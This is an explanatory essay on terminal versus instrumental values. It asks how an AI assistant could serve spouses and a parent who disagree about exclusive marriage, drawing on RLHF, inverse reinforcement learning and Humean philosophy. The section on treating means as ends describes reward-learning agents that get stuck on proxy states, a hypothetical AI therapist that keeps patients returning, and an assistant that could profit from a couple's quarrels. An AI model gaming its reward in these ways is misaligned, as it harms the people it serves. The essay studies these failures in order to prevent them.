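# Whose values should an AI serve when people hold conflicting terminal values about relationships and norms?

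## What is a terminal value, and why do relationships make the conflict hard?

A terminal value is something a person cares about for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something a person cares about because of what it leads to. Philosophers have drawn this distinction since antiquity, mostly using the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" value, but "terminal" became the common term among people who write about artificial intelligence. The distinction matters to them because many of them hope to build systems that work out what people want and act on it. If two people want different things only because they disagree about the facts, better information may resolve the conflict, but it may not bring them any closer if their terminal values differ. A system meant to serve both then has no obvious course.

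Suppose Ana and Ben are married. Ana believes marriage is exclusive, and when Ben asks why, she says only that this is what marriage is. Ben values the freedom to love other people. He loves Ana and wants to stay married to her, but a life in which he may love only one person seems to him less full. Ben's father, Carl, thinks nobody should live in an open marriage, including his son, his neighbours and couples he will never meet. All three eventually ask the same AI assistant for help.

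### Ends, means and preferences

The usual illustration of the distinction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* he imagines someone who wants to give a sick sister penicillin and wants her to live. If this person came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, and his wish that she live would stay exactly where it was. Yudkowsky then writes the case as a small decision model. Outcomes have utilities: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. Actions have probabilities of leading to outcomes: she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

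$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} U(o)\,P(o \mid a)$$

which gives 0.9 for penicillin and 0.3 for no penicillin. Terminal values sit in $U$. Instrumental values have no entry of their own; they come out of the probabilities. Swap the two probabilities and penicillin loses all its appeal, though $U$ has not changed at all.

Other values can outweigh a terminal value. Yudkowsky's character would withhold the drug if saving his sister meant the end of the Earth, but he would still care about her for her own sake. Ana might likewise put up with an affair if Ben's life depended on it, while still valuing exclusivity for its own sake.

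We can also use the model to distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about terminal values. Two people who argue over whether a gun ban lowers crime may both want less crime and differ only about $P$. Yudkowsky thinks an argument about female circumcision is not really a factual argument about how to reach a shared goal. Ana and Ben's disagreement could be of either kind. Ana may want exclusivity because she expects Ben to fall for someone else and leave, in which case data on how long open marriages last are directly relevant to what she wants. But the data are irrelevant if she would want exclusivity even in a marriage she knew to be safe.

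An observer sees a person's preferences, which are rankings of one option over another that the person states or shows by choosing. In both versions of the story, Ana would rather Ben turned down a dinner invitation from a woman he likes.

One way to find out which version is true is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, which is good because it brings them pleasure. At about that point, the person can only answer that it just is good. Ana gives that answer to the first question, which is decent evidence that exclusivity is a terminal value for her. It isn't proof, because, as Yudkowsky points out, people probably don't store the whole history of how their values arose, and Ana may have a reason she can't state when asked.

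### Four properties that come apart

Two other terms describe values like Ana's and are easily confused with "terminal". A pre-rational value is one that a person held before she had any arguments for it, and not because of them. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. The psychologists Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely significant, so that even comparing it with something ordinary is forbidden. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas goes further in *Philosophy of Devotion*. On his account, someone who makes a value sacred forbids both the trade and thinking about it, and lets no rational consideration disturb the commitment.

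Katsafanas thus links resistance to trade with resistance to argument. To serve Ana, it is better to ask separately where a value came from, what role it plays for her now, whether she will trade it, and whether it can change.

A value's origin doesn't determine whether it is terminal or instrumental. A man whose parents taught him never to lend money to relatives held the rule long before he could defend it. He now says that such loans breed quarrels and that he would lend happily if they didn't, so his value is pre-rational in origin but instrumental. A woman read about factory farming at thirty and found the arguments convincing. She now cares about animals for their own sake, so she acquired a terminal value through argument. A custom's role can also change between generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes how a society might come to avoid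 a food because a disaster followed a meal and people concluded that the gods were angry. The first generation avoids the food to placate the gods, but long after everyone has forgotten the disaster, a child recoils from it in disgust without trying to bring anything about.

A value can be terminal without being sacred. Many people love playing the piano for its own sake but would sell the piano to mend the roof. The reverse also seems possible. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports an experiment in which some Iranians held their country's nuclear programme sacred, though probably few of them wanted centrifuges as an end in themselves. People's choices may also contradict their claim that a sacred value has infinite weight, as Tetlock and colleagues concede. A father who says that nothing comes before his children but works most weekends gives an observer conflicting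 evidence about what he values.

Terminal values can fade. Someone who once lived for a football club may now forget to check the score. Sacred values seem to hold better. In the brain-imaging study *The price of your soul*, they were 96.4 per cent consistent after 6 to 14 months. They aren't fixed, though. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, notes that people often accept an outrageous trade once someone describes it as routine or tragic. Some of the most stubborn things about a person are habits rather than values. A woman may check the front door four times every night and wish she didn't. The philosopher John Dewey thought that habits work below awareness and that willpower alone rarely shifts them.

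When Ana says "that is what a marriage is", she gives some evidence about the role of exclusivity in her life, weaker evidence about where that value came from, and almost none about whether she would compromise on it or could change her mind. An AI system would be guessing if it treated her lack of a further reason as a sign of mere prejudice that a good argument would remove, or of a fundamental value that should be left alone. Philosophers have disagreed at least since David Hume about whether an argument could ever give her a reason to drop an end, as opposed to a means.

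### Do values really divide into ends and means?

Yudkowsky's model strictly separates utilities from probabilities, but he does not claim that people do. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel much the same to someone who believes them. Reducing crime is a means to protecting human lives and happiness, though it sounds like an end. Some opponents of a gun ban may value freedom as an end and others as a means. Yudkowsky describes the human goal system as a mishmash, and sorting it as a kind of archaeology in which errors are easy.

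Dewey had a deeper doubt, because he thought ends and means determine each other. Suppose a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and there's a bear on the far side. She now wants to go to the lake much less, because what she learned about the route changed what she wanted. The weight people give to different considerations can change too. A man who has always bought cheap, durable suits may find that style matters more once he needs a suit for job interviews, and having thought about it, he may go on valuing style. Dewey concluded that it is a mistake to look for fixed ends that exist independently of the situations in which people choose.

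Monroe Beardsley extended this into an attack on the whole idea of value for its own sake. He argued that all value is extrinsic, and that even if something did have intrinsic value, nobody could know it, so it could play no part in anyone's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that our not knowing whether anything has such value does not mean that nothing has it. This seems right, but it only defends the concept and does not help anyone sort Ana's values, which is the practical worry.

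People can also care about a thing for its own sake because of its connections to other things. Christine Korsgaard's example is a set of beautifully enamelled frying pans, which we prize for themselves, but only if they are useful. Shelly Kagan's is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which matters because of its history rather than its physical features. So even if exclusivity is useful to Ana because it saves her a lot of worry, she may also value it for its own sake.

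A more limited idea of terminal value survives all this and is still useful, though it doesn't give us a permanent list of a person's ends. For any preference, we can ask how much the person would still care about it if it stopped leading to something else she wants. Dewey himself leaves room for this question. He grants that deliberation eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear", although the person may reconsider that very thing on another day. "Terminal" then describes the role a value plays in one person's thinking at one time, and it is often a matter of degree. Suppose a third of Ana's objection would go away if she had a guarantee that Ben would never leave her. The other two thirds are the terminal part. She may well misjudge those proportions, since people are not good at answering such hypotheticals, but the question has an answer, and the answer affects what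 would count as helping her.

### How a machine learns what people want

Value learning is the family of methods by which an AI system infers what people want from their choices, words or ratings, so that programmers need not specify it all in advance. The system considers many candidate descriptions of what a person wants, predicts how the person would probably behave under each, and becomes more confident in the descriptions that fit the evidence. Suppose Ben declines three dinner invitations in a month. His refusals fit "Ben wants an exclusive marriage" and "Ben wants to avoid a row with Ana" equally well. More refusals will not distinguish the two, so the system has to assume something about how Ben's wants turn into behaviour, or look for a different kind of evidence, such as what he does when Ana would not mind.

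A widely used version, especially for chatbots, works from comparisons. The chatbot produces two answers to the same request, a rater picks the one she prefers, and engineers use many such picks to train a reward model, a function that takes a request and an answer and returns one number, $r$. Under a standard rule, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so A should win about 73 per cent of the time if it leads by one point, and half the time if the scores are equal. Training adjusts the function to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If a hundred raters compare an answer that takes Ana's side with one that takes Ben's, and they split fifty-fifty, the best fit to their picks gives both answers the same score. It would also do so if all hundred had been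 indifferent and picked at random.

The number also doesn't record whether a rater chose because of a terminal value, a belief about what makes marriages last, or a misreading of the question. The reason matters for questions about relationships, though it hardly would for a choice between two soup recipes. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. If that is right, the research literature has given little attention to why raters choose as they do. The paper also finds that researchers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and with language models that act as judges, and warns that this could close off other ways for people to contest the values a system ends up with.

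### Why relationships are harder than soup

If Ana likes olives and Ben can't stand them, they order separately. Several things stop them from treating their marriage the same way.

Ana wants an exclusive marriage with Ben, not just an exclusive marriage, which she could probably have with somebody else. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen argue in *A Distinction in Value* that a person can have value for their own sake because of their relations to others, and that this value doesn't reduce to the value of some state of affairs. If anything, the state of affairs matters because the person does. A utility function that only included "Ana is in an exclusive marriage" would miss this, and the best plan under it might be to find her a new husband. The description of the outcome needs to include Ben, and probably also how he came to stay, because Ana may not value his faithfulness if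 he has no choice.

The value also partly defines the relationship. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Ruth Chang imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Some philosophers hold that a friendship and a sum of money cannot be compared, and that this is part of what a friendship is. Tetlock and colleagues draw on that idea when they write that a person who puts a price on a friendship or a child disqualifies herself from the role of friend or parent. Chang argues that the philosophers have noticed an emphatic kind of comparability and mistaken it for incomparability. A system dealing with Ana can learn from this theoretical disagreement without settling it. If she refuses to say what monthly sum would make up for Ben's dates, the refusal may be part of being a wife as she understands it, and it would be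 a mistake to assume that cleverer questions will get a figure from her.

Compromise runs into the same problem. Ana thinks an open marriage lacks what makes a relationship a marriage. If Ben saw other people only on Thursdays, the arrangement would look like a midpoint to an outsider, but Ana may value it no more than the one he asked for.

Neither Ana nor Ben can get what they want alone. Ana can be faithful, but the marriage is exclusive only if Ben is faithful too. Ben can love someone else, but he can't do that and stay married to Ana unless she agrees. Divorce would free each of them to find a partner with matching views, but each would lose the person they wanted to be with.

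Whose life a value concerns also matters. Ana's wish to be faithful is about her own conduct. Her wish that Ben be faithful is about a life they share, so she has a stake in it that a stranger lacks. Carl's view is mostly about people he has nothing to do with, and writers on the subject call such preferences "external" or "nosy". But Carl will also share meals with whomever Ben brings home, so part of what he wants concerns his own family. The people involved also disagree about whose life is at issue. Ben considers whom he loves his own business, while Ana considers it a matter of their marriage, so an AI that treats the question as only about Ben's life has already taken his side.

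Suppose Ana asks the assistant to help her write a letter asking Ben to stop seeing a friend. The assistant has to work out whether her request reflects a value she holds for its own sake, a means to something else, or a mistake, such as a false belief about who the friend is. It has to decide how far to question her, from writing the letter as she asks to telling her that she is wrong about marriage. It also has to choose between people, because Ben later asks for help making his own case to Ana, and Carl wants a pamphlet.

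## Can a system tell a value from a mistake?

Suppose Ana turns down a better job abroad to stay near her parents. An assistant that helps with her next career decision has to interpret that refusal. She may care more about her parents than about the job, or she may have made a mistake and would be glad today if she had gone. Each case calls for a different kind of help, but the assistant can't tell them apart from the refusal alone.

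### Inverse reinforcement learning

Much of the technical work on this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell introduced the method in 2000, when economists were already inferring consumers' preferences in a similar way. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published use. Google Maps used data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the quality of its recommended routes improved by 16 to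 24 per cent.

Like any form of value learning, the method has to assume something about how wants turn into behaviour. If it assumed that people always take the best option, a single lapse could rule out the right answer. So most methods assume "noisy rationality", under which people usually pick better options but sometimes slip:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

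$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including later rewards. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always takes the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the rule engineers use to model raters' choices between two chatbot answers, and she picks an option whose $Q$ is two points higher 88 per cent of the time.

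The formula treats mistakes as noise. The worse a mistake is for the person, the less often it should occur, and over many observations mistakes should average out. But many real mistakes are systematic. If a woman checks her front door four times every night against her own wishes, a program that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she values the third and fourth checks.

### One refusal, three readings

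Now give Ana's options some numbers, with $\beta = 1$ throughout.

| Reading | Staying is worth | Going is worth | How she decides | Chance that she stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values closeness | 2 | 0 | Noisy rationality | 88% |
| She values her career but has a status quo bias | 0 | 1 | Noisy rationality, after adding 3 points to whatever leaves things as they are | 88% |
| She wants distance and plans perfectly badly | 0 | 2 | Noisy rationality with the sign flipped, so that she favours the worse option | 88% |

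In the first case, the assistant should look for good jobs nearby. In the second, it should perhaps encourage her to call the firm back. In the third, it should help her get away from her parents, since she apparently can't arrange it herself.

More observations may help. Suppose Ana had taken the job, and a firm in her home town then offered to bring her back on her old terms. The probability that she returns is 88 per cent under the first reading, but only 2 per cent under the status quo reading, where staying abroad now has a lead of four points. Her return would therefore be strong evidence against the status quo reading.

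However, someone who still thinks Ana is making a mistake can suppose that her bias comes from guilt rather than a preference for the status quo, and that guilt adds three points to living near her parents wherever she is when she decides. This version predicts an 88 per cent chance of choosing home in both cases, as the first reading does. The two differ only in whether the points are part of what Ana wants or come from something that interferes with it, and her behaviour can't show which. The third reading also makes the same predictions as the first in every case.

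### Why simplicity does not pick out the right reading

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It models a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner, which contains all of her rationality and biases, turns a reward function into a policy that specifies what she would do in every situation. Any planner and reward function that together produce her actual policy are a candidate explanation of her behavior. The proof assumes that the program already knows her whole policy, so watching her for longer would give it no new information.

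Their first result is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns Ana's policy whatever reward function it receives. Her behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Machine learning has several results of this type, and researchers usually get around them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this remedy fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue in four steps.

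First, running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Second, three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

- Ana wants nothing, and would act as she does whatever she wanted.
- In each situation Ana wants to do exactly what she does, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
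- In each situation Ana wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these is a program for Ana's policy with a few lines added. Third, the correct explanation, whatever it is, can be altered by putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. The two cancel, so the policy is unchanged, and the program is barely longer. Under this altered explanation, Ana wants distance. Fourth, the correct explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would contain many such details, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue do not follow from the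 policy.

The fourth step is the weakest, and they call it a conjecture. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that expresses the correct explanation in a single character, but only by building the language around the answer. The third step doesn't depend on how complex the correct explanation is, and its conclusion seems very hard to avoid.

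A cautious system might avoid relying on any one explanation. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) notes that even with a settled model of how people choose, many reward functions usually fit the data. Most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli would instead choose the action whose worst loss across all of those reward functions is smallest. If the assistant has narrowed the explanations to closeness or career, it could look for a job near Ana's home that is as good as the one abroad, since that would serve either value.

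Caution works only if the assistant already has information that excludes the reversed readings. Suppose the set contains both a reward function and its negative. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under the first is the distance from the best outcome, and its loss under the second is the distance from the worst. These losses add up to the range between best and worst, so one of them must be at least half that range. Caution can't reduce the larger loss below half, so the assistant needs some other source of information.

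### Testing for bias

Experiment is one possible source of evidence. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates. The user has a belief about each option, draws a guess from each belief, picks the option with the highest guess, and updates its beliefs based on what happens. An observer sees the picks but not the outcomes, and must judge whether the user perceives outcomes correctly.

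Biechy and colleagues first consider a fixed bias. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user notices every success but also mistakes 40 per cent of failures for successes. To her, the option seems to succeed 70 per cent of the time. Her choices will look exactly like those of an unbiased user whose option does succeed 70 per cent of the time, however long an observer watches. Biechy and colleagues prove this and check it by training classifiers to tell the two kinds of user apart, using 10,000 choice histories of each kind, up to 800 choices long. The classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

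Confirmation bias is different because the user discounts bad news more heavily the more she already believes in an option. After 1,000 choices, biased users had fallen short of the best option by 17 times as much as unbiased users. An observer who can interfere can detect the bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The observer could almost fully distinguish the two types after 16 rounds when it dictated the choices, and after 27 when users chose freely. In the worst case, 260 rounds were guaranteed to be enough.

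These numbers come from simulated users that the researchers built with this bias. The test can fail against a fixed bias, and nobody has yet shown whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues also say that sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real people, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

In the simulation, users care only about success, so sticking with an option that keeps failing is a sign of bias. In family life, people may have other reasons to persist. Suppose Ana visits her difficult father every Sunday, and she goes again after sixteen bad visits in a row. She may be fooling herself about how the visits go, or she may know they go badly and think that a daughter should visit anyway. The test would count her as biased in both cases.

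### Discounting biased ratings

Training a chatbot on raters' picks, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), normally uses one value of $\beta$ for every pick, as if all raters were equally reliable on all questions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each pick its own value. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a bias produced the pick, and then

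$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ sets how suspicious a pick must look before it loses much weight, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight drops. If one answer is really two points better than another, a rater with $\beta = 1$ picks it 88 per cent of the time, while a rater with $\beta = 0.1$ does so only 55 per cent of the time. A pick with a low $\beta$ thus carries little information about which answer is better, and training largely ignores it.

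To test this, Horter and colleagues took a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases and simulated raters who gave three biased picks for every correct one. A chatbot answered 42.4 per cent of the test questions correctly before training on these picks, about 1.7 per cent after training with a fixed $\beta$, and 67.6 per cent after training with the adjusted $\beta$. The gain depended on the judge, and was at most one percentage point for the four kinds of bias that the judge detected at close to chance.

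That is a large effect from a small change, but all the questions had right answers. In one classic problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which is wrong because, under probability theory, it can't be more probable than the first. The researchers could also use a few labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its answers were reversed.

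Ana's case has no such answer key. The same paper uses a smaller dataset that includes the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing something because of what one has already put into it. A judge trained to detect it might discount every rater who prefers the advice "stay, you have had twenty years together". Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's picks only where long-running psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence in Linda's case. But although experiments could show that shared history influences people's decisions about a marriage, they could not show that it shouldn't.

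### Mistaking means for ends

Reward learning can also go wrong when nobody is biased. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The paper argues that common methods fail to separate the two cases.

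Usually, a person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks one, and the learning method assumes that she adds up the reward within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone comparing two chess clips may prefer the one in which White captures the queen, though she cares only about winning. Because the method ignores her expectations, it assigns reward to the capture itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose by looking ahead in this way, and each comparison covers a single step, the learned function equals the value of each state (all the reward they expect to follow from it) plus a constant. The function therefore doesn't separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means.

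Even a little of this confusion can do serious damage. In their example, an agent moves between three states. The common state gives no reward and usually takes a long time to leave. It leads to an instrumental state, where the agent loses one point per step, and then to a terminal state, which gives a large reward once and returns the agent to the common state. Say the reward is 100 points and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned function wrongly gives the instrumental state 5 points. Completing cycles then earns about 1.03 per step under that function, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result available.

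Something similar happened in earlier experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but the learned function rewarded it for being high on the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually longer. A system that learned from therapists' transcripts might reward the one-minute successes and keep producing them, because a cured patient stops coming. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and the therapist is hypothetical, but a home assistant could plausibly follow the same pattern. If it learned to reward Ana and Ben's truces, it might earn the most reward when they kept quarrelling.

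The proposed repair comes from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. They score a clip by the reward within it plus a separate estimate of what the person expects afterwards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The method learns $r$ and $V$ together. It can separate them because $r$ accumulates along the whole clip, while $V$ depends only on where the clip ends. If two clips end in the same place, $V$ cancels and the choice between them depends only on $r$. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach some treasure and falsely believes that walking off the left edge of the map brings it back on the right. An earlier method would infer that she likes the left edge, but this one records her mistaken expectation in $V$ and leaves $r$ intact.

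Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned $r$ correctly ranks whole futures under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences. The second is that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue, in a world where the starting point makes no difference to the long run. The second assumption may suit a robot that can always return to where it started, but it suits a marriage much less well, since a divorce or a parent's death permanently changes what follows. The method also assumes that she prefers the clip whose imagined future is better by her own standards. It can therefore correct for false beliefs, but it would count Ana's guilt as part of what she wants.

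De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, attributes the problem to how researchers represent values. A utility function can record that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. He proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things she values. Suppose living near her father is worth 2 points to Ana. She thinks it raises the chance that someone will notice his illness early from 0.5 to 0.7, and early notice is worth 5 points to her. The higher chance of early notice accounts for 1 of the 2 points, and the other point would remain if a good nurse moved in next door to him. An assistant that knew this could predict what Ana would think of the nurse without having seen her hire one.

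### What stated reasons add

An obvious objection is that the assistant doesn't need to study Ana's choices, because she can explain them herself. She said she was staying for her parents.

What Ana says about her wants is also behaviour, and someone who gets all her plans backwards might describe her wants backwards too. The assistant therefore needs to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This very reasonable assumption rules out the idea that Ana secretly wants distance. It doesn't settle whether she values closeness or has a status quo bias, because a woman who simply dreaded change might also say sincerely that she was staying for her parents.

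People's judgements about themselves are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions in a survey can change how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In one study, participants gave different answers about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. If Ana calls her refusal a mistake on Monday and a decision she is proud of on Friday, the assistant still has to choose which judgement to believe.

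Reasons are more useful when they reveal how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite motives produce the same call, but we could tell them apart if we knew whether she was thinking about the cards or Bob's confidence.

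The assistant can try something similar with Ana. It can ask whether she would take the job if her parents moved to the same city, and whether she would move back if she already lived there without them. If she says yes to both, her reluctance is probably not just dread of change. But her answers can't separate love from guilt, because guilt about leaving her parents could also lead her to say yes to both.

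### Which assumptions are judgements of value?

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from watching behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a small number would let a machine learn the rest from data. This plan seems sensible, but the assumptions differ in kind, and only some favour one view of what is worth wanting over another.

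The assumption that people mostly pursue what they want and mostly mean what they say is neutral between Ana and a friend who thinks she should have gone, though no behaviour could refute it, as the trick with the minus signs shows. Findings about how people choose are neutral too. For example, irrelevant digits change what people will pay for chocolate. Calling this a mistake also requires judging that the digits have no bearing on what chocolate is worth, but the buyers themselves would presumably agree.

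Status quo bias is a harder case. People tend to keep what they have, but calling this a bias assumes that already having something is no reason to keep it. That seems right for an electricity tariff but wrong for a husband. Part of being loyal to people is giving them extra weight because they are already yours, so an assistant that subtracts three points to correct for status quo bias may be removing weight that comes from Ana's loyalty. Similarly, psychologists can measure how heavily someone discounts the future, but how much she ought to care about her career at sixty is a question of value. So is whether Ana's guilt is a pressure on her or just what caring about ageing parents feels like.

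A less obvious case is the assumption that a person's true preference is the one she would reach by careful deliberation. Horter and colleagues rely on it when they treat the unbiased answer as the one raters would give if they reasoned more slowly. This is hard to object to for probability puzzles, but Ana might make a careful list that favours the job and then feel sick at the airport. The assistant's designer has to decide whether the list or the feeling is better evidence of what she wants, and can't do so from psychology alone.

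People also make these judgements differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Engineers who train an assistant on human judgements of what counts as a mistake therefore have to choose whose judgements to use. Raters who expect adult children to live near their parents may think Ana's refusal needs no explanation, while raters who expect them to leave may look for a bias.

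## Can an argument give someone reason to drop a terminal value?

Ben wants to change Ana's mind about exclusive marriage, so he asks the assistant for the best case against it. The assistant could probably write a good one, and it might change Ana's mind. But she might also give in after a week of bad sleep or because Ben threatened to leave, and neither would show that she had been wrong to value exclusivity. A long tradition in philosophy holds that an argument couldn't show this either if the value really is terminal.

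### The Humean argument

The tradition goes back to David Hume, who allows only two ways for a passion to be unreasonable in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (Hume Texts Online). It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when a man mistakes his cat for a burglar and is afraid. Or it may lead someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. Otherwise, Hume thinks, reason can neither justify nor condemn it. He says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

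A modern version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if sound thinking could lead her to it from what she already cares about.
2. So a fact gives her a reason only if it connects with something she already cares about.
3. Facts about what a thing leads to can't show that she is wrong to value it terminally.
4. Therefore no argument from facts alone can show that a terminal value is irrational.

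The argument depends mostly on its first premise, and Bernard Williams gives the best-known defence of that premise in *Internal and External Reasons*. He calls everything that can motivate a person her "subjective motivational set". In one of his examples, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. A desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the action wouldn't satisfy it.

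Williams then considers Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however much he thought it over. The family must therefore mean an "external" reason, one that holds whatever he wants. Williams replies that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that people act on purpose only when something motivates them. Owen could therefore act on the family's reason only if he came to believe in it and the belief moved him. He would also have to reach that belief by deliberating correctly, because giving in to a stirring speech wouldn't show that he had the reason all along. But he can deliberate only from his present motivations. If they could lead him to enlist, he already had an ordinary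 internal reason, and if they couldn't, he has nothing to reason from. Williams concludes that the family may call Owen selfish, or say that things would go better if he enlisted, but that they are bluffing when they call him irrational.

By the same argument, Ben may tell Ana that she is unkind, or that they would both be happier in an open marriage. But he can't claim that rationality requires her to give up exclusivity unless that follows from something she already cares about.

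An argument might give someone reason to drop a terminal value. Williams's motivational set includes loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as desires, and deliberation can add to it or remove things from it. For example, someone may stop wanting a thing once he pictures more concretely what having it would be like. Williams also thinks we seldom know that a person couldn't reach a given conclusion by deliberating from his existing motivations. When a man says he has no interest in his health and we insist that he has a reason to take his medicine, we may be supposing that at some level he wants to be well. The Humean argument therefore rules out arguments that start from nothing Ana cares about, but other arguments could still give her reason to drop a terminal value. The third premise also covers only facts about what a thing leads to, and a terminal value can depend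 on other kinds of beliefs.

### Can reason supply its own starting point?

Followers of Kant reject the first premise, or at least the Humean reading of it. For Kant, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams (1998) explains, knowing that something is right is enough to give a person a reason to do it, and she can know this by reason alone. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, defends this view by separating the doubt that reason can determine what to do, beyond finding means to ends, from the doubt that it can move anyone to act without help from a desire. She argues that the second doubt has no independent force because it always presupposes the first.

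Korsgaard's argument, as Russell reconstructs it in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, starts from a kind of failure that Hume overlooked. Someone can want an end, see an easy way to achieve it and still not be moved. For example, a grieving widow might want to stay well and know that she needs to eat, but still not eat. Her failure to eat doesn't show that she had no reason to. Korsgaard concludes that a reason only has to be capable of motivating people insofar as they are rational, and that grief, rage or illness may prevent it from motivating them. If there were principles of pure reason about how to act, the capacity to respond to them could be part of the motivational set of every rational person, including Owen.

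Russell thinks Korsgaard's argument evades the question. Suppose someone claims that cold flames can set things alight and, when asked how, says that anything a cold flame fails to light isn't flammable. He has explained how he uses the word "flammable", but not how the fire would start. Similarly, Korsgaard says that pure reason must move people insofar as they are rational, but doesn't explain how it does so. Russell doesn't claim that this proves Hume right, only that the second doubt survives her argument.

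Korsgaard also observes, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008), that most philosophers assume reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but have said little about why. If that rule also needs a defence, Humeans can't just assume it while demanding a justification for every other rule.

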